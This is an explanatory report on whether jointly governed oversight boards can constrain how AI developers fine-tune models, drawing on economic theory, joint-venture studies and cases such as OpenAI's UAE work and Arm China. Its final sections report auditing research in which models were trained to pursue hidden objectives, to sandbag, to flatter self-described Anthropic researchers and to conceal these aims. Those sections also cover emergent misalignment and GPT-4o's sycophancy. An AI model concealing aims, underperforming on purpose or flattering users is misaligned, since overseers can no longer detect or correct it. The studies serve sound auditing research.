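# Can jointly governed oversight boards constrain how AI models are fine-tuned?

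## The board, the decisions and the case for doubt

A joint venture is an organisation that two or more parent organisations own and govern together, each contributing something the others lack. Manufacturers and oil companies have long used joint ventures to enter countries where they needed a partner with land, licences or political standing. AI developers now have similar reasons to look for partners abroad. In an AI joint venture, the technical partner supplies the model, skilled staff and usually the computing infrastructure. The local partner, which may be a government, company or community body, supplies market access, data, knowledge of the language, legal standing or public legitimacy.

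The two sides may also set up a joint oversight board, with members from both, to approve, refuse or review decisions about the model. The local partner appoints the board's local members. The board formally gives the local partner a say in how the model behaves, but that say may have no real influence when the other side employs the people who understand the model and runs the machines that hold it.

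Those machines hold the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Few can afford to produce good weights from scratch. According to *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a policy statement from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, only a small number of countries can build the most capable models themselves.

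Fine-tuning is a common way to adapt an existing AI model. It means training the model further, on selected data or rewards, to change how it behaves. The work often has two stages. In the first, engineers train the model to imitate a collection of good answers; Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's description of this stage. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) towards whatever scores well. Both stages change the weights, but people mostly can't tell from the weights how the model will now behave, so they find out by testing it.

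### Eight decisions in a fine-tuning project

A hypothetical venture builds a voice assistant for a country whose main language has little presence online. The technical partner, a foreign AI developer, runs the servers. The local partner, the national telephone company, supplies several thousand hours of recorded speech and holds the licence required to offer the service. The oversight board has eight seats, four for each side. Approval takes five votes, so the local members can block any proposal by voting together.

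To fine-tune a model for this speech venture, someone has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. The behaviour aimed at. Should the assistant answer in the standard language or in the caller's dialect, and what should it do when a caller raises a subject that local law restricts?
2. The data. Engineers choose which recordings to use, who transcribes them and which to leave out. If most of the speakers come from the capital, the assistant will understand the capital best.
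3. The reward or the written specification. Somebody has to define a good answer, whether through examples, a scoring rule or a document of principles.
4. The tests. Which callers, which questions, and what error rate counts as a pass?
5. The choice among trained versions. One candidate may hear rural speakers better, while another refuses fewer harmless questions.
6. Release: when, to whom and with which restrictions.
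7. Later updates, each of which can reopen all the earlier decisions.
8. Withdrawal: who can take the model offline or restore an earlier version, and on what grounds.

The early decisions do much to shape the model and are the hardest for outsiders to see. By the time of release, the developer has spent the money, and a board that first learns of the project then can only approve or reject the finished model.

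Approving a written specification also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. OpenAI publishes a specification, the *Model Spec*, and trains and tests its models against it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the models still fall short of it. Training can lag behind revisions to the document, it can teach behaviour that nobody intended, and it never covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that fail in new situations. A board that approved the specification would therefore need the test results to know how well the model follows it.

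Changes that look harmless one by one can combine badly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, with several changes, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The new version flattered users excessively, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes which had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. A board voting on them separately could have approved every one on good evidence. OpenAI soon withdrew the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it conceded that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users across every culture, which is a fair argument for local versions.

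A board that meets four times a year would fall behind the pace of model updates. Willison noted that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had gone through five major updates by May 2025, about a year after its launch. The board would also miss changes that involve no training. An operator can put standing instructions in front of every conversation, and OpenAI lets outside developers use explicit instructions to steer a model's tone and even its point of view, within safety limits. If the speech venture's board has authority only over fine-tuning, the developer can change the assistant's manner this way without a vote.

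### What it means to constrain a decision

In this report, a board "constrains" a decision if its objection would change what the technical partner does. A board can meet, vote and publish minutes without having that effect.

Suppose the developer in the speech venture plans to release a version in June that often mishears rural callers. The board constrains the release if an objection from its local members would make the developer wait until August, retrain on more rural recordings or drop the version. Waiting would be a small constraint and dropping the version a large one. If the developer would release it in June anyway, the board has not constrained the release, whatever rights the founding agreement gives it. A board's influence can also vary between decisions, so the same board might be able to delay a release but have no effect on the choice of data.

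The test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which no one can observe. Voting records are therefore limited evidence of a board's power. A powerful board may approve everything it sees because engineers drop whatever they expect it to refuse. Frequent refusals can also occur under a powerless board, if the developer had already lost interest in the proposals it refused. The useful evidence comes from open disagreements in which the developer had a reason to go ahead.

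OpenAI responded differently to concerns about its models in two episodes, neither of which involved a joint board. Some of its expert testers raised concerns about the GPT-4o update before launch, but OpenAI launched it anyway and rolled it back three days later (FXStreet, *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT*, 2025). In June 2026, OpenAI gave way to White House worries about its GPT-5.6 model and agreed to let the government preview its latest models (Combs, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026). The testers had spent far more time with the model than an outside official could, but the White House presumably had more to threaten the company with. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that knowing a model well doesn't necessarily bring influence over it.

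A board can pass this test and still do harm. Local members might object to an accurate answer because it embarrasses their government, and if the developer gives in, the board has constrained it for the worse. This is a realistic possibility in the Gulf.

### OpenAI and G42 in the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments help with building data centres and a ChatGPT customised to their language and culture, in coordination with the US government (OpenAI, 2025). The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the first pilot. At a conference that month, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said of partner countries, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). The remark leaves unclear whether the steering includes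 influence over training.

Albergotti (2026) gave a more specific account on 6 February 2026, in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. G42 is an AI conglomerate based in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI officials said that the two companies' fine-tuned ChatGPT was for the UAE's government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might carry content restrictions. The most pointed claim, that the UAE hopes the chatbot will take a political line in keeping with the monarchy's, comes from one person who worked on the project. OpenAI would still offer its global ChatGPT in the country, adjusted where Emirati law prohibits certain content. The company was fine-tuning the existing model because retraining it from the start would cost too much, and every decision on the list above arises in fine-tuning.

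G42 has more money and political weight than a typical local partner. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, and leads the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund. Albergotti adds that an investment vehicle backed by G42 bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. The two companies have been partners since October 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. If G42 cannot influence training, the telephone company in the speech venture is unlikely to do so. Even if G42 can, the reason may be its money, and it might have had the same influence without a board.

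On the day of Albergotti's report, OpenAI published its localisation policy, which allows changes to language or tone but not to the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, its response must indicate what type of information is missing and why. The "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibit certain uses everywhere, including persecution, mass surveillance and manipulation.

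Under this policy OpenAI can supply the dialect and legally required omissions, as long as ChatGPT flags the omissions. A slant towards the monarchy looks forbidden, but OpenAI applies the rule on substance and balance to products that it offers directly to consumers, while the red lines cover every deployment. A version for government use might therefore fall outside the stricter rule, though the published text is unclear on this.

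OpenAI also sets the rules alone. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the *Model Spec*, and OpenAI says a broad group of its staff approves the final text. Outsiders can send feedback, and the company says it has made many changes in response, but they have no vote. The published limits therefore restrict what a local partner may ask of OpenAI, but give that partner no way to constrain the company.

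Estonia is a milder case. According to OpenAI, the country's education ministry leads a nationwide deployment of ChatGPT in education through the AI Leap Foundation, using a version that incorporates local curricula. The ministry has a real role in deployment, but that does not necessarily include any say over training.

The next large public step in the UAE came on 2 November 2026, when Abu Dhabi bodies signed four agreements with OpenAI (Gulf News, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, 2026). Two bring OpenAI's models into the state oil company and Mubadala, a sovereign investor. A third commits OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to five years of joint work on AI adoption in government, business and education. The fourth covers a government scheme in which AI helps officials check permit and certificate applications against regulations. A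 senior official said that partnership began early in the year (Essaid, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, 2026). The computing runs inside the UAE through OpenAI's local service, and officials keep the final decision on each application (Stanciuc, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, 2026). So far the scheme consists of one pilot, on food imports (Free Press Journal, *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*, 2026).

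An Abu Dhabi department leads and governs that pilot. According to the public description, it governs the use of a model, meaning the regulations given to the model and the officials accountable for the result. No one has announced that the department has a vote on how OpenAI trains the model. The accounts of the November agreements do not mention the tuned ChatGPT, so its current status is unclear.

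No joint board with decision rights over the UAE version is publicly known, although a private contract could provide for one. The closest precedent is the joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue that a board in the speech venture's position would make no difference even if it existed, and that the number of its seats is beside the point because seats are not control. The argument has five premises:

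1. The board can judge only what someone tells it and what its members understand.
2. The technical partner controls both.
3. Whoever runs the servers can act despite a refusal.
4. The local partner's leverage shrinks as the technical partner learns.
5. Leaving hurts the local partner more than it hurts the technical partner.

Therefore the board cannot constrain how the technical partner fine-tunes the model.

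In the speech venture, the local members learn about a new version from the developer's staff, who also chose the tests, ran them and explain the results. Even insiders may not fully understand a model. OpenAI concedes that nobody can hold all of a model's behaviours, its training process and the consequences in their head. This supports the first premise but slightly weakens the second, because a developer that does not fully understand its own model cannot fully control what others discover by using it. Rural callers, for example, will notice when the assistant mishears them.

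Even if the local members learn enough to refuse a version, the developer's engineers can still load it onto the servers, and anyone calling the model has no direct way to tell which version they are using. This problem is familiar in computer security. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while running, or being suspected of running, another.

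The telephone company would respond by threatening to withhold further recordings and the licence. The fourth premise matters here because once the developer has trained on the recordings, what the model learned is in the weights, and the telephone company cannot easily take it back. Meanwhile, the developer's staff get to know the market and the regulator. It is harder for the telephone company to catch up with the developer's technology, and developers do not want to make it easy. OpenAI's first listed principle for country partnerships is to extend and maintain its own technology leadership.

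The remaining option is to leave the venture. If it collapses, the developer loses one country's customers, while the telephone company loses the assistant unless it can find another model. Schwartz reported that Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, suggested on the panel with Kwon that countries could rely on open-source models for specific uses where other costs grew too high. How far the fifth premise holds depends a good deal on how well such a replacement would work.

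The first two premises would keep the board from forming a well-founded objection, and the last three would let the developer ignore one. The last three matter more. Local members who know too little can refuse for that reason and withhold their votes until the developer explains itself, so if a refusal has force, the board's ignorance becomes a problem for the developer too. A defender of the board therefore does not have to show that the telephone company's appointees understand reinforcement learning as well as the engineers do. It may be enough to find something that the developer needs and cannot take, learn or replace. But refusing without understanding a version blocks good versions along with bad ones, and a developer that responds with misleading test results may still get its fifth vote.

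## Formal control and effective control

Withholding a vote helps the local members only if the vote decides something. On paper it does, because the developer needs five votes and has four. This power to refuse is a form of formal control, the right to decide as set out in shares, board seats, contracts or law. Effective control is the ability to determine what people actually do. The local members have some effective control if the version of the model that callers reach in June depends on how they voted in May.

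An owner has a claim on the venture's profits and assets. Decision rights often come with that claim, but the founders can separate the two. The telephone company could own 60% of the speech venture and have no seat on the oversight board, or own none of it and fill half the seats. The venture itself may not own the model, because the developer can keep the weights and rent out their use.

Influence is broader than control but less dependable. Anyone who shifts a decision has influence over it, whether or not they have a right to decide. A newspaper that reports on misheard callers may have influence, and so may a minister who phones the developer's chief executive. Influence can be strong. The White House, for example, got an early look at OpenAI's models without having a seat at the company. But a minister who relies on phone calls can't be sure that the next one will work.

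### Why a board approves what it does not understand

Formal control can bring little effective control, even where everyone respects it. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explained why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, using a model of a superior and a better-informed subordinate. They call formal control "formal authority" and effective control "real authority."

In their model, the principal has the right to choose one of several possible projects or none, and the agent investigates the projects and proposes one. In the speech venture, the agent is the developer, and the projects are candidate versions of the assistant. Suppose for now that the local members are the principal and can pick the version themselves, although their veto doesn't give them that power.

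At the start, nobody knows what the versions would do. Each side separately puts effort into finding out, and in Aghion and Tirole's model it learns either everything or nothing. The developer then tells the local members as much as it likes, and they decide. If they know what the versions would do, they choose the one they like best, whatever the developer proposed. If they don't know, choosing for themselves is dangerous, because at least one version would seriously harm them. They do better to accept the developer's proposal, provided that the developer's favourite version has some value for them on average. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and it gives the developer effective control even though the contract stays the same.

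A little algebra makes the argument exact. Let p be the probability that the local members learn what the versions would do, and q the probability that the developer does. B is the members' gain from the version they like best, and α is the fraction of B that they can expect from the developer's favourite. On the other side, b is the developer's gain from its own favourite, and β is the fraction of b that it can expect from the members' favourite. Before subtracting the cost of finding out, the expected gains are:

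Local members: pB + (1 − p) × q × αB

Developer: pβb + (1 − p) × q × b

With probability p the members are informed and choose for themselves, which gives the first term in each line. If only the developer is informed, the developer's preferred option goes through. If neither side is informed, nobody releases anything and both sides gain nothing. So α and β measure how closely the two sides' interests match, and p determines how much that matters to the members. If α were 1 and the developer were always informed, the members would lose nothing by staying uninformed.

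### The speech venture in numbers

Suppose that only two of the candidate versions are useful. The local members want the one that recognises rural callers' speech most accurately, and the developer wants the one that costs least to run. The chance that these are the same version is 40%, and the chance that the developer can tell which version is which is 90%. If the members identify their favourite themselves with probability p, and otherwise accept the developer's recommendation, their favourite is released with probability p + (1 − p) × 0.9 × 0.4.

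Members who know nothing have no effective control, but they still get their favourite option 36% of the time because the developer happens to want it too. A local partner that liked many of the releases over several years could wrongly conclude that its board had worked. Members who are informed half the time get their favourite in 68% of cases.

That calculation leaves the developer's effort at 90% however often the members override it, but in Aghion and Tirole's model the agent adjusts its effort. Knowing which version it prefers is useful to the developer only when the members don't choose for themselves, so each extra unit of knowledge is worth (1 − p) × b to it, and it stops investigating when the extra cost exceeds that. The developer therefore investigates less when the members are better informed. If its costs rise with the square of its effort, q, then q falls linearly from 90%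 when the members never know the versions to zero when they always do.

| Chance that the members are informed | Members' favourite released, developer's effort fixed | Members' favourite released, developer's effort falling | Nothing released, developer's effort falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 36% | 10% |
| 25% | 52% | 45% | 24% |
| 50% | 68% | 59% | 28% |
| 75% | 84% | 77% | 19% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

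Knowledge still helps the members in every row, but less than it first seemed to. In the middle rows, the venture also releases nothing about a quarter of the time because neither side did the work.

When the two sides mostly agree, partial checking can leave the board worse off than no checking. If the chance that they want the same version rises from 40% to 80%, members who know nothing get their favourite 72% of the time, while members who are informed half the time get it only 68% of the time. With these figures, members would have to be informed in more than about 61% of cases before their checking made up for the effort it discouraged. A local partner that mostly agrees with the developer may therefore do better by not supervising it than by supervising it partially.

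The figures are invented, and a real developer's effort would probably fall less, because a company that sells the same model in many countries will test it anyway. The developer is most likely to cut the work it does only for this venture, such as collecting rural speech or writing tests in the dialect, which is also the work the local partner most wants.

The effect also does not apply to every kind of check. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases like embezzlement and tax evasion, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong and closer checking makes people behave better. If the contract forbids the developer to train on recordings whose speakers have withdrawn consent, the local members can check as often as they like without discouraging anything useful. The risk arises when they second-guess choices that have no agreed right answer, such as which of two decent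 versions to release. Over many decisions, members could also earn a reputation for stepping in only when a great deal is at stake for them, which would leave the developer a reason to work on the other decisions.

The members partly decide how much they know. In the model, they investigate until the cost of learning a little more equals (1 − αq) × B, so they investigate more when they have more to gain and less when they expect the developer to be informed and to share their preferences. Suppose, in the example with 40% agreement, that investigating is so expensive that the members are informed only 14% of the time. Cutting that expense to a third would mean they were informed 49% of the time, and would raise their chance of getting the version they want from 41% to 58%. An evaluator employed by the local partner might be worth more than a fifth seat that brought no new knowledge.

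The developer may not want the members to learn, though. When the members have authority, it gains from helping them only if β is greater than q, meaning that it does better with an informed board than with its own chance of getting its way. With 40% agreement and members who are informed half the time, q is 45%, so the developer does slightly better by keeping quiet. With 80% agreement, it would share what it knows. The developer is most likely to keep secrets where its interests conflict with the members', which is also where they most need the information. In the basic model, an agent that holds the right to decide has no reason to withhold information, so a local partner that insists on formal control may be told less. Aghion and Tirole doubt that the agent would still be this open if money could change hands over the decision.

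Time pressure also favours the developer. When a product will soon be out of date, each week of checking uses up a larger share of its useful life, so the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model checks less thoroughly. They remark that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have no choice but to approve the annual report. A board that first hears of a new version at the quarterly meeting is in the same position. A board that may only withdraw a version after release has even less control, because stopping a running service is expensive and the members will do it only when the harm exceeds the expense.

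### From choosing to refusing

The speech venture's actual members can refuse a version but can't choose which one is released, so even when they know a better version exists, they can't get it released by refusing this one. If both sides would rather have either version than none, the result depends on which side would lose less by waiting. The basic model leaves out this kind of bargaining power.

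Aghion and Tirole list partners in a joint venture as an example of principals with different aims, but they reach no general conclusion about them. Conflict may make a veto more likely and push each partner to inform itself instead of trusting the other. If the partners decide more collegially, the agent may play them off against each other. The speech venture is also unusual because the developer, which is the agent, fills half the seats on the board that acts as principal, so its appointees vote on versions its own engineers propose.

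Members without prior knowledge can still use refusal to obtain evidence. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a project that would leave the principal worse off than no project. An uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent supplies evidence that rules this project out. The telephone company's appointees could likewise refuse every version until the developer showed that a version didn't fail on emergency calls. This gives some support to the idea that uninformed members can shift the burden of proof to the developer. But it works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the other side can verify immediately and without expense or effort. A table of test results that only the developer can reproduce doesn't qualify. Refusal would also protect the members only from the worst version, without getting them the one they preferred.

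### Even boards, uneven control

Parent companies also divide control of a joint venture in more ways than a single yes-or-no vote can capture. In *Control and Performance of International Joint Ventures* (1989), the management scholars Michael Geringer and Louis Hebert distinguished three dimensions of a parent's control: scope (the range of activities it controls), extent (how much control it has over them) and mechanisms (the means it uses, such as board seats, vetoes, the appointment of managers, contracts and reporting rules). *Control, innovation and international joint venture performance* (2019) still described their definition of control as the most widely adopted.

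Four board seats are therefore one mechanism of control, and we can infer little from them about its scope or extent. If the developer must consult a telephone company on all eight decisions in a fine-tuning project, the company's control has wide scope but small extent. A company that decides only which recordings to use, but decides this alone, has control of narrow scope and full extent. The second arrangement might well do more for rural callers, even though it looks more modest on an organisation chart.

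In *Bargaining Power, Management Control, and Performance in United States-China Joint Ventures* (1994), Aimin Yan and Barbara Gray compared four manufacturing ventures to see how such arrangements worked in practice. They interviewed both American and Chinese managers, which matters because a parent company that dominates a venture may sincerely describe it as an equal partnership.

For each venture they assessed bargaining power, control and performance. They judged a parent's bargaining power by what it contributed, such as technology or local knowledge, how much it needed this particular deal, and what alternatives it had. To measure control, they looked beyond the board at who nominated the senior managers and whose structures and procedures the venture followed. They measured performance by how far each parent had achieved its own aims, so one parent could succeed while the other failed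 in the same venture, which a single profit figure would not have shown.

In two of the ventures, which Yan and Gray called OfficeAid and DailyProduct, the parents had equal numbers of board seats, but the American parent had more control on every other indicator. Counting seats alone would have missed this difference. Where control was unequal, the parent with more bargaining power generally had more of it, and the parent with more control generally achieved more of what it wanted.

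DailyProduct doesn't fit the last part of that pattern well. Its Chinese parent had less influence over management, but targets written into the contract seem to have protected it. A target is easier for the weaker partner to use than a vote, because the partner only has to check whether the promised result has arrived, not judge each decision. In the speech venture, the equivalent would be a maximum error rate for rural callers. The DailyProduct finding is the most encouraging in the study for a local partner, but it rests on one company.

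Four cases can show that an even board and uneven control may occur together, but not how often they do. Yan and Gray used analytic induction, revising their theory with each case, so it was bound to fit these four ventures reasonably well. Their evidence came largely from managers' own accounts, and managers whose side was doing well might remember having had more say than they did. The balance of control also changed as the ventures aged.

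### Whether shared control works

Larger studies help answer the question of frequency, but their findings conflict on whether sharing control is a good idea. Peter Killing studied 37 joint ventures, mostly in North America and western Europe, for *Strategies for Joint Venture Success* (1983). Ventures that one parent dominated tended to do better than those that both parents ran together. Killing thought shared management was harder because two parents with different habits and aims had to agree before the venture could act.

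Paul Beamish found nearly the reverse in developing countries. In his mid-1980s work on 66 ventures in 27 countries, those that the foreign parent dominated tended to do worse than those in which the local parent shared control or led. A foreign manufacturer in an unfamiliar market makes mistakes that a local partner could prevent, but a partner without any say has little chance to do so. The speech venture resembles Beamish's ventures more than Killing's in this respect, because its developer doesn't know the language.

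Neither result establishes the direction of causation. Both parents may get involved in managing a venture because they are worried that it is failing, and the second parent may stay out of the way because the venture is succeeding.

Donald Lecraw's *Bargaining Power, Ownership, and Profitability of Transnational Corporations in Developing Countries* (1984) helps to separate ownership from control. Among 153 foreign subsidiaries in five South-East Asian countries, success dipped at middling levels of foreign parent ownership and was highest where the parent owned most. Success was more consistently related to effective control over the most important parts of the business. But Lecraw measured success as the parent company saw it, and parents may well rate subsidiaries more highly when they do as the parent wishes.

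In *Control and Performance in International Joint Ventures* (1997), Reidar Mjoen and Stephen Tallman report a similar pattern from a survey of about a hundred ventures with Norwegian parents. Parents that supplied important resources gained control over particular activities, which made them feel they controlled the venture as a whole. Those with more control were more satisfied with the results. A large shareholding was a less effective way to gain this control. A local partner can therefore gain some control by supplying something important, such as speech recordings, but the developer can do the same by supplying the model.

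*A Dual Parent Perspective on Control and Performance in International Joint Ventures* (2001), which compared foreign and Chinese parents of ventures in China, offers the finding most directly relevant to the weaker side. For foreign parents, performance was correlated with both overall control and control over specific activities. For Chinese parents, it was correlated only with specific control. If the same holds for AI ventures, a telephone company should worry less about having half the votes on everything and more about fully controlling a few activities, especially the choice of recordings and the rural tests. The result is a correlation from manufacturing ventures during China's joint-venture boom, and it is more useful for identifying which kind of control to examine than for estimating how much difference that control would make.

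Killing, Beamish and the others studied control in general, and later researchers studied boards. In *Board representation in international joint ventures*, Cuypers, Ertug and colleagues (2017) argued that a foreign partner's share of the seats follows its share of the equity, but that the link depends on the venture and the host country, because boards do different work in different places. The split of seats can therefore reflect how much each partner invested and, in part, what the founders wanted the board to do.

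A board may not use all the control it formally has. Reuer, Klijn and Lioukas (2013) concluded in *Board involvement in international joint ventures* that a board's involvement depends on what is efficient for each venture. A board can provide useful administrative control, but local managers know the host country, so it can make sense to leave some decisions to them. Low involvement may therefore be deliberate rather than a sign of capture. In an AI venture, the same reasoning favours leaving some decisions to the developer, whose staff are usually closest to the technical work.

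Klijn, Reuer and colleagues (2013), in *Performance Implications of IJV Boards*, found that board involvement can improve an international joint venture's performance, particularly when the venture covers many business functions or its parents compete in the same markets. The second condition resembles the situation in the UAE, where OpenAI planned to offer its global ChatGPT alongside the version it was tuning for the government. A developer with two such products has both to protect, so an attentive board may be worth its cost.

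But a venture can perform better without the local partner gaining power. For example, an active board might raise profits by helping the developer's managers decide faster. The board studies support the claim that boards can be useful, but they are weak evidence against the view that the technical partner decides what happens. The older surveys, which emphasise what each partner supplies, give that view some support.

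### Arm China: a vote that nobody carried out

Aghion and Tirole assume that a principal can always reverse an agent's decision once she knows enough to want to. That assumption did not hold at Arm China, where the board voted to remove the chief executive in June 2020 but could not enforce its decision for nearly two years.

The British chip designer Arm, then owned by SoftBank, held 49% of its Chinese joint venture, and investors led by the Chinese fund Hopu held the rest, according to South China Morning Post's *UK chip firm Arm wrestles for control of Chinese joint venture*. Allen Wu was the venture's executive chairman and chief executive. After a whistle-blower's complaint and an internal investigation, the board voted on 4 June 2020 to remove Wu and appointed two vice-presidents as interim co-chief executives. Arm said that Wu had put the shareholders' interests at risk. One concern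 was an investment fund that Wu had set up without the board's knowledge, according to sources cited in Caixin Global's *SoftBank's Arm Ltd Says China CEO Fired for Serious Irregularities* (2020). Wu has denied any conflict of interest.

Wu stayed and still had the company's registered seal, or chop, which works in China much as a binding signature does elsewhere. Wu was also still the company's legal representative, the person the state registry lists as able to act for it. Caixin Global reported that Wu could use the seal to block changes to the registration, so the board could not simply file the paperwork for a successor. Che reported a statement in which Arm complained that Wu had "refused to relinquish the company chop and step down".

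Wu's side disputed the validity of the board's decision and did not claim a right to defy it. Yicai Global's *Board Decision to Replace CEO Is Illegal, Arm China Says* reports that on 10 June Arm China, still under Wu, announced that the meeting had broken the rules for convening one and that its resolution therefore had no legal force. Formal control is vulnerable to this kind of challenge, because whoever has effective control can carry on as before while lawyers argue over whether the board made a valid decision at all. Accounts also differ on how united the owners were. Caixin's sources said that the venture's shareholders backed the removal, while a source told Yicai Global that Arm was fighting the Chinese investors for control. If the owners were divided, the board's mandate to remove Wu was weaker than the vote suggests.

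Making one person both chair and chief executive of Arm China probably made matters worse. *Board leadership structures in international joint ventures* (2020) warns that a chair may favour one partner over another, and says partners might want to separate the two jobs where conflict is likely. It adds that well-specified contracts can limit what a chief executive with both jobs may do. But at Arm China that person also held the seal, and somebody would still have had to enforce a better contract against them.

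The replacement of Wu went through in late April 2022. Arm had gone to court for new registration documents and a new seal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced*, and Renchen Liu and Eric Chen took over as co-chief executives. TechPowerUp reported that the board's vote was unanimous this time. PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage* attributed the delay to the seal, which had let Wu ignore the board and carry on. The following week, GamesIndustry.biz's *Ousted Arm China CEO is refusing to leave the company* reported that Wu was refusing to leave even after the company had removed Wu as legal representative.

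Wu was an executive, and the dispute was over who ran the company rather than over a technical decision, but the case helps distinguish two weaknesses that are easy to confuse. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal loses effective control because it lacks information. Arm China's board had the information, the votes and, by most accounts, the owners' support. It lost effective control because Wu held the company seal it needed to carry out its decision, so more expertise on the board would not have helped.

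The vote still helped Arm by giving it grounds to ask the authorities for a new seal. Once they had recognised a new legal representative, the old seal lost most of its value. A local partner that could turn to a court or a registry in the same way would have some means of enforcing its rights, but it might wait a long time. At the pace that Willison counted for GPT-4o, a developer would have released nine or ten major updates between the first vote against Wu and the day his replacements took over.

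## Whether a board can tell what fine-tuning has done

Arm China's directors knew enough to vote Wu out, but the speech venture's local members may not know enough to reach a decision about a new version of the assistant. According to the sceptic's first two premises, they can judge it only by what someone tells them and what they understand, and the developer controls both. How true that is depends on what the developer shows them and how much even an expert could learn from it.

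### What the developer could show the board

The local members can always phone the finished assistant, because anyone can. They get any further access only if the developer grants it or the contract requires it.

| What the members see | What they can learn from it | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The finished assistant | How it handles the calls they think of making | Behaviour that only unusual questions or particular callers bring out |
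| The developer's test results | Scores on the faults the developer chose to measure | Faults that nobody measured |
| The written specification | What the developer intends | Whether the model behaves that way |
| The training data | Whose speech is missing, and which answers the model learned to imitate | What the model will make of those answers elsewhere |
| Unrestricted text access to the model behind the assistant | Behaviour outside the normal chat format | Anything the model conceals well |
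| The weights | Traces of training inside the model, and any test they care to run | Most of it, unless they have specialists and suitable computers |

A developer will probably be reluctant to hand over its data or weights, because a competitor could use them. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has demonstrated some ways to run checks without exposing this material. With the research group EleutherAI, it carried out an outside safety audit of proprietary training data while keeping the data private. It also worked with Anthropic and a British government institute on tests inside secure hardware, where neither side had to reveal its secrets. Developers therefore have less reason to refuse an audit on grounds of secrecy, but they still have to agree to it.

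### Looking for a hidden aim

The best-known comparison of different levels of access is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a study led by Anthropic. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring rule instead of doing what the designers wanted, and to conceal this aim. Four teams that had not been told about this training then looked for what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only question the model from outside and did not find it.

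One failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. But *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another exercise in which outside access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. Both results support the sceptic, because a local partner usually has access like the fourth team's.

*AuditBench* used an AI investigator instead of human teams, in order to repeat the search many times. Its researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and made 56 versions, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of deferring to users who are wrong. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned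 each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual question-and-answer format. Tools for reading the model's internal workings, which require access to its weights, did less well. On the easiest versions to audit, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on versions with the stronger training against confession, they slightly lowered it. Success averaged 22% across the tools on the hardest versions, which had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and then received that stronger training. On those versions, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

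A local partner might therefore gain more from unrestricted text access than from a copy of the weights, and text access would be easier for a developer to grant. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 result, because the successful human teams also had the training data, which the AI investigator did not have.

One hidden behaviour should particularly worry a board. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who mentioned working at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An assistant that treated ministry staff differently from farmers could likewise satisfy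 every board member who phoned it.

These rates are only a rough guide to what a real audit would achieve. Ten guesses is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely. But Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model a local partner could now use to investigate.

### What the training data gives away

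The local members might reasonably ask to read the training data. They speak the language, and they could spot bad transcriptions or missing regions without knowing how training works. Predicting what the model will learn from the data is much harder.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and in a coding model from the Qwen family. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) lists malicious advice and deception among the results.

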